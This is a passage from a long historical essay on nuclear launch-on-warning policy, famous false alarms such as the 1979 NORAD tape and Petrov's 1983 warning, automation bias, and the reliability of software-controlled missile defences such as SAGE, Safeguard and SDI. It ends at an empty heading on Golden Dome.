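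Satellites made launch on warning practical in the early 1970s. Blair recalled practising it a hundred times as a launch officer between 1972 and 1974, while officials in Washington were still debating whether to adopt it. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Fred Iklé, who ran the arms control agency, called the posture accident-prone. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and the Pentagon's leaders mainly wanted to keep the Soviets uncertain about American intentions. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said it did the United States no harm to look irrational on this point, an idea close to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". The Air Force planned to prove the capability by launching a Minuteman missile from California in response to a satellite's signal, but the deputy defence secretary cancelled the test.

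On 1 October 1979 a new edition of the war plan took effect, with a specific option for launching Minuteman missiles "under attack". The Joint Chiefs defined this as a launch after warning and before the first impact, which is the same as launch on warning, although the name suggests waiting for explosions. During the 1980s planners added bombers and submarine missiles to the option. Clifford Johnson tried unsuccessfully to challenge this capability in court.

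### Odom's objections and the case for keeping the option

That autumn Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote a memo asking Brzezinski to have the new option withdrawn. He argued that leaders could not rely on the warning system to show that the American missiles were under attack. He also thought that nobody had worked out what the strike was for, since many of its targets were Soviet silos that would already be empty, and hitting them could provoke a major Soviet response. Finally, he warned that if the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the explosions from the hurried strike would destroy many of the warheads following it, an effect planners call fratricide. The memo probably went no further than Brzezinski.

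Better sensors could have addressed the complaint about warning, but the strike would still have lacked a purpose. Pentagon reviewers had already found that planners had not chosen the missile force's targets to meet any specific objective. The reviewers recommended a broad set of military targets for the new option, but the plan that Odom read did not follow this advice.

Supporters of the option cared more about its effect on Soviet planners than about the strike itself. In 1970 Harold Brown, who became Carter's defence secretary in 1977, argued that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". In the earlier deterrence calculation, this ability reduces the attacker's gain, G, because his warheads may hit empty silos. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, added that a president should have some choice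 other than absorbing the attack and replying with whatever remained.

Brown wanted the capability without a doctrine that committed anyone to use it. The RAND analysts agreed that the United States should develop it for its deterrent value, but advised against announcing it or making the survival of the missile force depend on it. President Reagan's directive NSDD 13 later took a similar position. But such a capability consists largely of drills, checklists and expectations, which create the pressure on the president whether or not the government calls them a policy. In 1978 Pentagon analysts warned that relying on the option would require a system for quickly passing launch authority to someone else if communications with the president failed.

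Whether the benefit of launch on warning was worth this pressure depends mostly on the submarines. Paul Nitze, a veteran official and a hawk, thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis but feared that vulnerable silos might force the United States into it. He listed abandoning land-based missiles and moving the force to sea as one alternative. American submarines already gave Soviet planners good reason not to attack, so launch on warning probably added only a little deterrence.

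George W. Bush criticised the quick-launch posture as a candidate in 2000, and Barack Obama called for reducing the role of launch under attack, but neither took the Minutemen off alert. Burr notes that, from 1996, legislation barred presidents from doing so on their own. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) urged the government to drop the option, partly in the hope of persuading China not to adopt it. The group pointed out that new warning systems tend to give more false alarms in their early years.

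### 3,703 routine conferences

After two false alarms in June 1980, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Barry Goldwater, a Republican, to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains how warning staff sorted real threats from false ones. Whenever a sensor reading needed an explanation, the command posts held a telephone conference. These conferences had three levels, each bringing in more senior people.

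| Conference | What it was for | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Readings with harmless causes, or changes to the sensors | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Detections that might threaten North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Bringing in senior officers and protecting forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | Bringing in the president | 0 |

The routine conferences averaged about seven a day, rising to about 12 a day in 1980. The satellites detect the infrared signature of a missile's exhaust, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can have similar signatures. A less sensitive system would pick up fewer of these but might miss a launch. NORAD's staff told the senators that computers and communications equipment also produced false data themselves, perhaps two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records before June 1980.

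In their report, Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because the people in the system had judged the data correctly. Defenders of the missile force still cite the report. A writer for Warrior Maven uses it to argue that talk of near misses is greatly exaggerated, since no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

The four threat assessments had different causes. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. The duty officers telephoned Odom at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise, and one at first seemed to be on a threatening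 course. The other two assessments came from the best-known American false alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980.

### The moon, a test program, a chip and the sun

On 5 October 1960, the first BMEWS radar, at Thule in Greenland, had been in service for less than a week when it picked up echoes from the rising moon. The radar judged distance by timing its echoes. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent out more pulses, so the equipment can mistake it for a later pulse's echo from something much nearer. Borning writes in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that NORAD's system reported a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty.

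Wainstein and colleagues give a calmer account, in which the computers predicted no impact points and both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. They do not record how long the alarm lasted. Wright found that some accounts describe a sense of panic and others a routine check. Officers also had a political reason to doubt the alarm, since the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Engineers later changed the equipment to filter out such echoes.

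The specification had required the system to reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, according to the Air Force historian Ray in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, but apparently not from the moon. Ray also describes a second type of radar that would reduce false alarms by tracking individual objects. The Air Force had postponed it to save money, and construction at Thule began only that October.

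On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon falsely showed a full-scale Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. According to the National Security Archive, technicians were testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display, though people usually blame a training tape loaded by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault. NORAD officers had asked for a separate computer for such tests but were refused for lack of money.

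The alarm lasted less than six minutes. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that the display was realistic enough to deceive the staff at first. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes officers going back to the raw satellite and radar data, which showed no missiles. According to Brown's report to Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*, SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within a minute.

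NORAD continually sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. The messages had the same format as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 and 6 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip turned some of the zeros into twos.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memo to Carter, gives the sequence of events on 3 June. SAC's screen showed two missiles and then 200, and within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. After six minutes the screen showed 2,020 missiles, and after 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200. It then showed 220 more, all supposedly already landed. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes. Borning says the alert lasted a little over three minutes, but Brown's detailed record is the better evidence.

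Officers suspected an error almost from the start, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's own screen stayed normal because it received its data by another route, so the people responsible for judging the warning could not see what they were sending out. NORAD left the system running to find the fault, and the false alarm recurred on 6 June. SAC started its engines again and stood down after 17 minutes. Brown admitted that a program installed after the first alarm to catch a repeat had failed.

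On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that monitored the Soviet warning satellites (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Shortly after midnight the system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov's orders, according to RFE/RL, were to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he reported a malfunction.

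According to Physics Today, Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because he expected an American attack to begin with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. DePastino says that he took about five minutes to decide and then waited 15 to learn whether he was right, while Petrov himself spoke of 23 minutes. Investigators found that the satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* reports that his superiors reprimanded him for gaps in his logbook.

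Podvig doubts that Petrov prevented a war single-handedly, since a warning from him would have gone to other people who would also have had to believe it. This seems right, but those people would have had less time than he did and known less about the satellites' weaknesses.

### What one warning is worth

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack beginning in any half-hour is one in a million. Suppose also that a sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and falsely reports an attack in one half-hour out of 10,000. There are 17,520 half-hours in a year, so the sensor would give about 1.75 false alarms a year, close to the rate that NORAD's staff described for their computers.

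Only about 1 per cent of this sensor's warnings would be real, even though it is so rarely wrong. In a billion half-hours, attacks would begin in 1,000, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms in the other half-hours, so only 990 of about 101,000 warnings would be real. Most people would guess that a warning makes an attack very likely, because they overlook what statisticians call the base rate, here the one-in-a-million chance that an attack begins in any given half-hour.

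If a second sensor is just as good, works in a different way and makes its mistakes independently, both sensors will detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks. They will give a false alarm together in only one half-hour out of 100 million, or 10 times in the billion. Of 990 double warnings, 980 are real, so the chance of attack rises to about 99 per cent. The American rule that satellites and radars should confirm each other is based on this reasoning. The McDonnell Douglas analysts called the chance of both failing together "infinitesimal".

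This depends on the sensors being independent. If every false alarm came from a fault they shared, such as a common computer, the second warning would add no information and the chance of attack would still be about 1 per cent. Even if only one false alarm in a hundred came from a shared fault, there would be about 1,000 double false alarms in the billion half-hours, and the chance that a double warning was real would fall to about 49 per cent.

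Both American alarms came from faults in data or links that the command posts shared. In November 1979 several posts showed the same attack because they were all displaying NORAD's data. In June 1980 the fault was in the shared communications link. Staff found the errors because the satellites and the radars watching for submarine missiles also sent their data directly to each post, but Hart and Goldwater note that reports from the northern radars reached the other posts only through NORAD.

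The size of the attack matters as well as the number of sensors. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with five missiles, and false alarms often look like that, the probability that Petrov's warning was real was much lower than the 1 per cent in the example. But his reasoning would have failed against an enemy who began with a small attack so that it would be mistaken for a false alarm.

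A crisis raises the base rate of attack. If the chance of attack in a given half-hour rises to one in a thousand, the chance that a warning from a single sensor is real is 91 per cent. It may be reasonable for officers to take warnings more seriously in a crisis, but a faulty chip is just as likely to fail then as at any other time. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the American alarms, argued that they could have gone much worse if relations with Moscow had been tenser or if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time. The Soviet training launch of March 1980 came less than three months before the chip failed.

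### Automation bias

Automation bias makes false alarms more dangerous, because people who accept a machine's report without checking it do not consider other evidence. In experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues in the 1990s, volunteers monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, those using it were more likely to miss the event than those without it. Many also followed the aid's advice when it was wrong, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

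The story of Brzezinski's phone call shows how this could affect a launch decision. In Gates's version, Odom woke him at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom rang back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States must hit back, and was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The second call had given him only a larger number, probably from the same faulty source, but he took it as confirmation. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, while Burr's earlier account dates them to 1980. The June 1980 alarm fits the hour better, since it began at 2.26 a.m. in Washington.

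Procedures can contain the same bias. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. Afterwards, in most circumstances, he had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting them. Starting the engines was a sensible precaution because crews could switch them off again. But on 3 June, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because the checklist for a threat assessment conference had triggered its departure.

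Staff who see a dozen harmless readings a day may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real one. Brown told Carter that he was determined to prevent this. The senators wondered whether the command posts could have recognised a real attack if it had followed a burst of false data. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, was disturbed by what he called complacency about false alerts. Training staff to doubt warnings makes them slower to believe a real one, and launch on warning leaves no time for that delay.

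A president has even less protection against automation bias than the officers, because they can look at the raw data and he hears only a confidence level and a list of options. He can help most by judging whether an enemy attack is plausible at that moment, and he needs time to do that.

### *Fail Safe* and Sidney Hook

In Sidney Lumet's *Fail Safe* (1964), warning staff detect an unidentified aircraft, and SAC sends its bombers to their waiting points near Soviet territory. The intruder turns out to be an off-course airliner. As the alert ends, a component fails in a machine at SAC headquarters, and one group of bombers receives a genuine-looking order to attack Moscow. Soviet jamming prevents the crews from checking it by radio.

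By the time the jamming stops, the crews have passed the point after which they are ordered to ignore voices, because an enemy could imitate one. The group's commander hears from both the president and his own wife, but he flies on. American fighters run out of fuel chasing the bombers. Generals at SAC then help the Soviets shoot the bombers down, over the protests of some of their own staff. One bomber gets through and destroys Moscow. The president has already agreed to have an American bomber destroy New York, to convince the Soviet leader that the attack was an accident and so prevent a full war.

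The crews' rule makes automation bias an order, because they must trust a machine's coded signal over the president's own voice. The officers who wrote it had a good reason, since bombers that an enemy could turn back with a fake recall would be useless as a deterrent. But a recall code known only to the real headquarters would have blocked fake recalls and still allowed real ones. The bombers are slow enough to give the president hours to call them back, and the rule prevents him from using that time.

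The film follows a 1962 novel by the political scientists Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, who claimed in the preface that the laws of probability made such an accident certain eventually. Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and firm anti-communist, attacked the book in his 1963 pamphlet *The Fail-Safe Fallacy*. He objected that an event can be possible without being inevitable. He also argued that Burdick and Wheeler had misrepresented the Air Force's system, which was designed to bring the bombers home if it broke down, because crews had to turn back unless they received an order to attack. He thought a book that frightened people about their own defences would weaken the West's will to resist the Soviet Union.

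Hook was right that an accident is not logically inevitable. If the chance of one stayed at 1 per cent each year, the chance of avoiding one would fall to half after 69 years and keep falling towards zero, which is what the novelists had in mind. But if engineers halved the yearly chance every year, the total risk over all future time would be only about 2 per cent. Nobody has shown the risk falling so steadily, however. Engineers fixed the false alarms caused by the moon, but later systems failed for unrelated reasons. Wright makes this point about Thule, where the fault lay in something that nobody had considered when designing the system.

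Hook's engineering argument covers equipment that goes silent, but equipment can also fail by producing a message. In June 1980 a faulty chip did this, in the format of a real attack report. It produced a false warning but not a false launch order, because turning zeros into twos would not have created the codes that a crew needed. The accident in *Fail Safe* was therefore much less likely than the novel implied. The same disaster could more plausibly happen if a president responded to a false warning with a valid launch order.

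Hook's political objection raises a fair question about policy, though not about whether the accident could happen. A country that dismantled its deterrent for fear of accidents might face a greater risk of attack. But critics of launch on warning, including Nitze and McNamara, wanted to keep deterrence and base it on forces that could survive an attack, so that nobody would have to rush the decision to launch.

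### *A House of Dynamite*

In Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), the warning is real. Radars are tracking a single missile flying towards Chicago, but the satellites missed the launch, so nobody knows who fired it or whether it was deliberate. The film shows the same period of less than 20 minutes three times, first with the staff of the White House Situation Room and a missile defence base in Alaska, then with the general who commands the nuclear forces, and finally with the president. Two interceptors fail to stop the missile, and the Pentagon later disputed the film's account of how often interceptors fail.

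People make all the decisions in the film, and none of them is careless. The president is at a public event away from the White House when the crisis begins. He then boards a helicopter with an officer who opens the Football and explains the strike options, while his advisers argue by telephone. The general wants to strike the country's enemies before they can take advantage of the confusion. A deputy national security adviser, who has been speaking to the Russian foreign minister, asks the president to wait.

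The usual argument for hurrying does not apply here, because launch on warning exists to save missiles from an attack on their silos, and one warhead aimed at Chicago threatens almost none of them. The president could wait for the impact, or for evidence of who was responsible, and still have the submarines and nearly all the land-based force. The general argues that other countries' forces are already starting to move and that waiting would give up the initiative. He may be right, but this is a judgement about other governments that radar data cannot settle.

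The procedure nevertheless pushes the president to answer before the missile lands. His staff have rehearsed a conference that leads from warning to options to an order, with no obvious point for deciding to wait. Petrov's instructions similarly told him to pass the warning on, and he disobeyed them. The president in the film has the authority to wait, but nobody in the helicopter has practised it. Bigelow ends the film before the president gives his answer.

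## Air and missile defence run by software

A president with missile submarines can find out what has happened before he retaliates. The defenders of a city cannot wait, because an interceptor (a weapon fired to destroy an incoming aircraft or missile) is useless once the attack has landed. Engineers have therefore given computers more of the work in defence than in retaliation, and officials have talked more openly about leaving people out of the decision to fire.

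### How little time there is

The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a report to the Pentagon from a panel of computing specialists, divides the flight of a long-range missile into phases.

| Phase | How long it lasts | What the defender has to hit |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | Several minutes | One large, hot, fragile rocket |
| Midcourse | 20 to 30 minutes | About ten warheads per missile, hidden among decoys |
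| Terminal | As little as 40 seconds | The warheads, after the air has slowed the lighter decoys |

The boost phase is the most attractive time to attack a missile, because one hit destroys all its warheads and decoys before it can release them. It also leaves the least time for a human decision. *SDI* (1988), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives the example of an interceptor that travels at eight kilometres a second and so takes 250 seconds to cover 2,000 kilometres. If the enemy rocket burns for five minutes, the interceptor must leave within 50 seconds of the launch, but a satellite may need a minute to spot the rocket. An interceptor 1,000 kilometres away must leave within 175 seconds. In Blair's timeline, the officers who judge the warning have until the fourth minute, which is too late for either interceptor. Soviet engineers could have cut the time further by building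 faster-burning rockets.

The number of targets is a separate reason to use computers. The Department of Defense's *Defensive Technologies Study* (1984) considered attacks with more than 3,000 missiles and 30,000 warheads. Even a president who had already decided to defend the country would need a computer to assign interceptors to targets. A country could automate that task without automating the decision to open fire, but some officials expected to automate both. *SDI*, an article in the January 1987 issue of the American Institute of Physics magazine *Physics Today*, quotes one official who thought a defence might have to react so fast that "there would be no time to wake the President".

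### SAGE and BOMARC

SAGE, short for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, defended against bombers, which gave its operators far more time than missiles would have. The Air Force opened the first of its direction centres in 1958, each with two very large IBM computers, one of them a spare. Radar stations sent their readings by telephone line. The computer combined the readings into tracks and displayed them on screens, where operators selected a track by pointing a light-sensitive "gun" at it. They compared unknown tracks with the flight plans of known aircraft, and an officer decided whether to send a fighter. The computer then worked out a course to the target and could steer the fighter through its autopilot, leaving the pilot to look at the target and fire.

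BOMARC, a pilotless winged missile that entered service in 1959, took off vertically, flew at more than twice the speed of sound and followed steering commands from the SAGE computer until its own radar picked up the target. An officer, not the computer, had to order the launch, but after that no one checked the target by sight. The intruder that starts the alert in *Fail Safe* is an off-course airliner, which a fighter pilot could recognise through his window, but a BOMARC would have flown on and exploded. The later model carried a nuclear warhead of about ten kilotons, two-thirds the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Under Eisenhower's advance permission for air defence, a commander could in some circumstances have ordered such a launch without asking the president.

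SAGE could be tested against something close to a real raid, an advantage no missile defence has had since. Three times between 1960 and 1962, the United States and Canada grounded civil aircraft for hours so that their own bombers could play the part of Soviet ones. Officers could watch how the system performed and then correct it.

### Safeguard and Licklider's objection

President Nixon proposed Safeguard in 1969, mainly to protect Minuteman silos. Its long-range interceptor would explode a warhead of several megatons above the atmosphere. A smaller interceptor would stop whatever got through, in the last seconds before impact. Both needed nuclear warheads because engineers could not rely on guiding an interceptor close enough to destroy its target without one.

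J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist who had run the Pentagon's computing research programme, wrote in a 1969 book compiled by critics of the Safeguard missile defence system that large programs had repeatedly cost more and taken longer than planned. He argued that programmers made such programs reliable by using them and correcting the faults that came up, which they could not do with Safeguard because only a nuclear attack would put it fully to use.

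His objection had less influence than the physicists' arguments about decoys and blinded radars. In *Arguments that Count* (2013), a history of the missile defence debates, Rebecca Slayton argues that this was because physicists could give Congress calculations, while computing was too young a field to have an agreed way of showing that a program was too complicated to trust. Software became a central issue only in the 1980s, after software engineering had become an established discipline.

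The army completed one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it down within months. In tests over the Pacific, Safeguard's software had successfully guided interceptors to single missiles, but nobody found out how it would have handled hundreds of warheads at once.

### Ten million lines of code

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way of making nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as "Star Wars". Its planners wanted orbiting weapons to attack missiles as they rose, and further layers of interceptors to stop the surviving warheads.

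James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, led the Department of Defense study that laid out the programme, and more than 50 scientists and engineers worked on it. They expected the software to be harder to develop than the hardware. The software would need about ten million lines of code, and the computers would have to work for ten years without maintenance. Each layer of the defence would be partly independent, with its own sensors, weapons and rules of engagement.

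Fletcher's team argued for a layered defence. If each of three layers lets 10 per cent of the warheads through, only 0.1 per cent get past all three, or 30 out of 30,000. Building three such layers would probably cost less than building a single layer that was 99.9 per cent effective.

That multiplication works only if the layers fail independently, as with the two warning sensors discussed earlier. Suppose there is one chance in 20 that an attack exposes a fault in software that all the layers share, so that the defence stops only a tenth of the warheads and 27,000 arrive. The expected number of arrivals is then about 1,400 instead of 30, almost entirely because of the shared fault. The layers also affect each other without a shared fault. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that poor performance early in the battle would let more warheads through to the later layers and might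 overload them.

### Why Parnas resigned

David Parnas was well suited to advise on this software. He had spent more than 20 years studying how to write reliable programs, including eight on software for military aircraft, and he had no objection to defence work. He joined the Pentagon's panel on computing for SDI but resigned on 28 June 1985. With his resignation letter he enclosed eight short essays, which he published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

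Parnas began by explaining why tests reveal less about software than about other engineered products. If an engineer adds a little weight to a bridge, it bends a little more, so tests at a few loads are a good guide to the loads in between. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change in input can completely change the output, so passing some tests gives no assurance that the program will work in similar cases. Software also lacks the repetition that makes computer hardware easier to test. Hardware has many states too, but engineers build it from thousands of copies of a few small circuits that they can test exhaustively.

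Programmers get round this by trial and error. According to Parnas, companies release a program when the rate of new errors has fallen to a level managers accept, not when anyone knows the program is correct. Users then find more errors. Programmers also debugged military software in the field. Helicopters carried them out to Navy ships, and soldiers' trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on the walls.

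SDI would have ruled this out. Parnas listed six features of its software, which amount to the following difficulties:

- Programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet warheads and decoys that the Soviets could change on the day.
- The attack would damage the network of computers in ways that nobody could predict.
- No realistic test was possible before the system's first use.
- The war would be too short for people to intervene much, and far too short for them to repair the program.
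- Calculations would have to finish on time, although nobody could say how many there would be in the worst case.
- The system would be larger than any before it, and its sensors and weapons would each have complicated software that kept changing.

He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

Parnas doubted that artificial intelligence could help, because the programs of the time copied the rules of human experts and no human was an expert at telling warheads from decoys in flight. He also noted that the proofs of program correctness he had seen covered well under 500 lines, though much longer programs have been proved correct since 1985. His other objection to proofs applies to programs of any length. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may describe the enemy's decoys wrongly.

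### The Eastport panel's reply

The Eastport Study Group, the panel Parnas had left, reported in December 1985. Its members agreed with much of what he had written. They thought that software was running up against "inflexible limits" of complexity and reliability, and that a full-scale test was impossible short of war. But they concluded that engineers could develop the software within several years if the Pentagon changed the design of the whole defence.

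The Eastport Study Group blamed the contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and leaving the software for later, expecting it to take less than 5 per cent of the cost. Their designs depended on sharing complete, up-to-date information across the system. The group proposed dividing the satellites into battle groups that could fight with little help from each other, while a central command kept overall authority and a general picture of the battle. A missile defence can lose track of one warhead without spoiling its record of the others, whereas a bank that fails to record a transaction will have incorrect accounts.

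Close coordination would stop two groups from shooting at the same target, but the panel found that in some cases this improved performance by only about 20 per cent. Without close coordination, the programs would be simpler, one group's failure would not spread to others, and engineers could test a few groups to work out how the whole system would perform. The Air Force already did this with its missiles. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 per cent of the force to hit theirs, because one missile's failure doesn't normally cause another's.

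How much this helps depends on why the groups fail. If there are 100 groups and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, about five will be lost, and the chance of losing 20 or more is about one in ten million. If they all run the same program, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the attack exposes a flaw in it, there is a 5 per cent chance of losing every group at once. Loose links protect against faults that spread, but not against a fault that every group has from the beginning. Tests of a few groups would miss such a fault if they did not resemble the attack.

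Having different teams write different programs for different groups would help less than one might hope, because programmers tend to find the same things difficult. In a 1986 experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance.

### Parnas's answer and the telephone network

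Parnas had already addressed fault tolerance in his essays. He had seen software keep working after a partial failure only where engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a late answer did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a missile defence. An enemy would choose which satellites to attack, and would have good reason to attack several at once.

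The computer scientist John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", disagreed. In his notes, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he argued that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even very complex programs. He cited an equally long AT&T program for switching telephone calls, which had worked when the company turned it on, although it had not been completely tested beforehand.

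The Office of Technology Assessment drew the opposite conclusion from the telephone network, which had become highly dependable only after long use and many modifications. Both descriptions can be true, because a program can work on its first day and still need years of correction before people can depend on it. AT&T's engineers also knew how callers behaved, and no caller was trying to defeat the program. The example shows that a very large program can work the first time, contrary to a sweeping version of Parnas's argument, but it gives little reason to expect the same under attack.

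In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, whose advisers included Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport panel, judged that there was a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real battle. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of the system's performance. SDI officials replied that they could manage the software and test it adequately, noting that the military had put Minuteman and the Navy's AEGIS ship defence system into service without complete tests. Minuteman is a weak comparison because, as the Eastport panel said, its missiles do not depend on each other. AEGIS is a better comparison, though its crews could practise against real aircraft and missiles, as SAGE's operators could against real bombers.

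The two sides disagreed partly about what the defence was for. In *Star Wars Software* (1986), a reply to letters in the journal *Science*, Cohen and Seitz complained that Parnas and another critic were pursuing their own crusades and not answering the panel's report. Parnas took his standard from Reagan's speech. He argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986) that a country could not give up deterrence if nobody trusted its defence. The panel had a more modest aim, which was to keep Soviet planners from being reasonably sure that an attack would succeed.

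A Soviet planner who thought a missile defence had an even chance of working would have to allow for it, so it would deter him to some extent even if its programmers did not trust it. But a president who wanted to scrap his missiles would need to know that the defence worked. Parnas's argument therefore defeats Reagan's original goal, but leaves open whether an unreliable defence would be worth its cost as an addition to deterrence. By 1988 SDI's managers had disowned the goal of a shield that would stop every missile. The government never deployed the space-based weapons, and the Clinton administration closed the programme in 1993.

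### What the computers would have decided

The Office of Technology Assessment also listed the steps of the battle. Computers would authorise firing on orders from a higher authority if one was available and "as pre-authorized if not". In its hypothetical example for the boost phase, if three or more intercontinental missiles went up within a minute, computers in orbit would launch interceptors when they detected the fourth, without a further human order.

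Under the designs of the time, people could still have put the system on alert, released the weapons, switched to a backup program, and chosen among prepared tactics for the terminal phase after seeing how the earlier phases had gone. Only putting the system on alert would normally happen at a human pace, over minutes or hours. Releasing the weapons is the most important step. Someone who does it after the warning arrives has decided to fight, even if a computer then chooses every target, while an officer who does it in advance during a crisis has chosen only the rule the computer will follow.

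A threshold of four launches would have kept the computers from reacting to one stray reading, but it would have been too low to screen out some of the false alarms on record. The Soviet satellite system reported five launches to Petrov in 1983, and an American system making the same mistake would have fired if the reports had come close enough together. The threshold would also have left a person to decide whether to fire at a single missile launched by accident or by a rogue officer, which is the attack that a limited defence has the best chance of stopping.

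### Is an interceptor a lesser thing to delegate?

The Eastport Study Group thought that a purely defensive force might not need as much human control as a retaliatory one. The space-based weapons it had in mind could not damage anything on the ground. If a computer fired one at a false alarm, the interceptor would fly to an empty part of the sky, whereas firing a Minuteman missile at a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

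The difference affects how sure one should be before firing. In the example used for Perimeter, retaliation made sense only if a leader was at least 67 per cent sure of an attack. Suppose that wasting an interceptor counts as a loss of 1, and that letting a real warhead land when the interceptor would have stopped it counts as a loss of 1,000. Firing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the warning is real exceeds about one in 1,000. A warning that is 99 per cent likely to be false would justify firing an interceptor but fall far short of justifying retaliation. A machine that fires by default makes sense on these figures, but they assume that a mistaken launch does little harm.

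**Nuclear interceptors.** A mistake with a nuclear-armed BOMARC or Safeguard missile would have had serious consequences. In a 1987 interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas recalled that Safeguard's designers could not say when an interception would take place over Canada, because the software took no account of the border. Such an interception would have meant a nuclear explosion over Canada to protect the United States, with no Canadian having a say at the time. Eisenhower's relaxed view of nuclear air defence was reasonable for bombers over the Arctic, but not for warheads in their last seconds above North Dakota. Letting a device fire such an interceptor by itself would mean automating a nuclear launch decision, and the weapon's defensive purpose would not make that decision less serious.

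In October 1979 an American radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile. Firing a non-nuclear interceptor at it would only have wasted the interceptor and created more debris. Such errors matter mainly when interceptors are scarce, since an enemy could launch cheap decoys to use them up before the real attack.

Air defences have shot down civilian and friendly aircraft by mistake. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the AEGIS system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew believed that it was descending to attack. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both its crew after the Patriot's software classified the aircraft as a missile. The operators had about a minute to decide. Human control prevented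 neither disaster, and the *Vincennes* crew fired despite correct computer data, so more human control does not always make defence safer.

Boost-phase interceptors strike over another country's territory in the first minutes of a rocket's flight, before anyone can be sure where it is going. The rocket might be carrying a satellite or astronauts, so an error would destroy another government's property or kill its citizens. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that most of these weapons could attack satellites before they were good enough to stop missiles, so other governments would have reason to see them as more than defensive.

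Letting software fire a conventional interceptor that protects a city in the terminal phase is therefore much less serious than letting it launch a retaliatory strike. The interceptor's mistakes happen close to home and rarely look like an act of war, although Patriot and AEGIS show that someone has to keep friendly and civilian aircraft out of its way. Delegating the use of an interceptor in orbit is more serious, though less so than delegating retaliation, and a nuclear interceptor belongs in the same category as the retaliatory missiles.

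An automated defence could also make the human decision about retaliation easier. The Eastport panel noted that the system's sensors could give leaders more time, and a president who trusted his interceptors to stop a small attack would have less reason to answer it before it landed. In *A House of Dynamite*, both interceptors fail and the president loses that reassurance.

### Golden Dome

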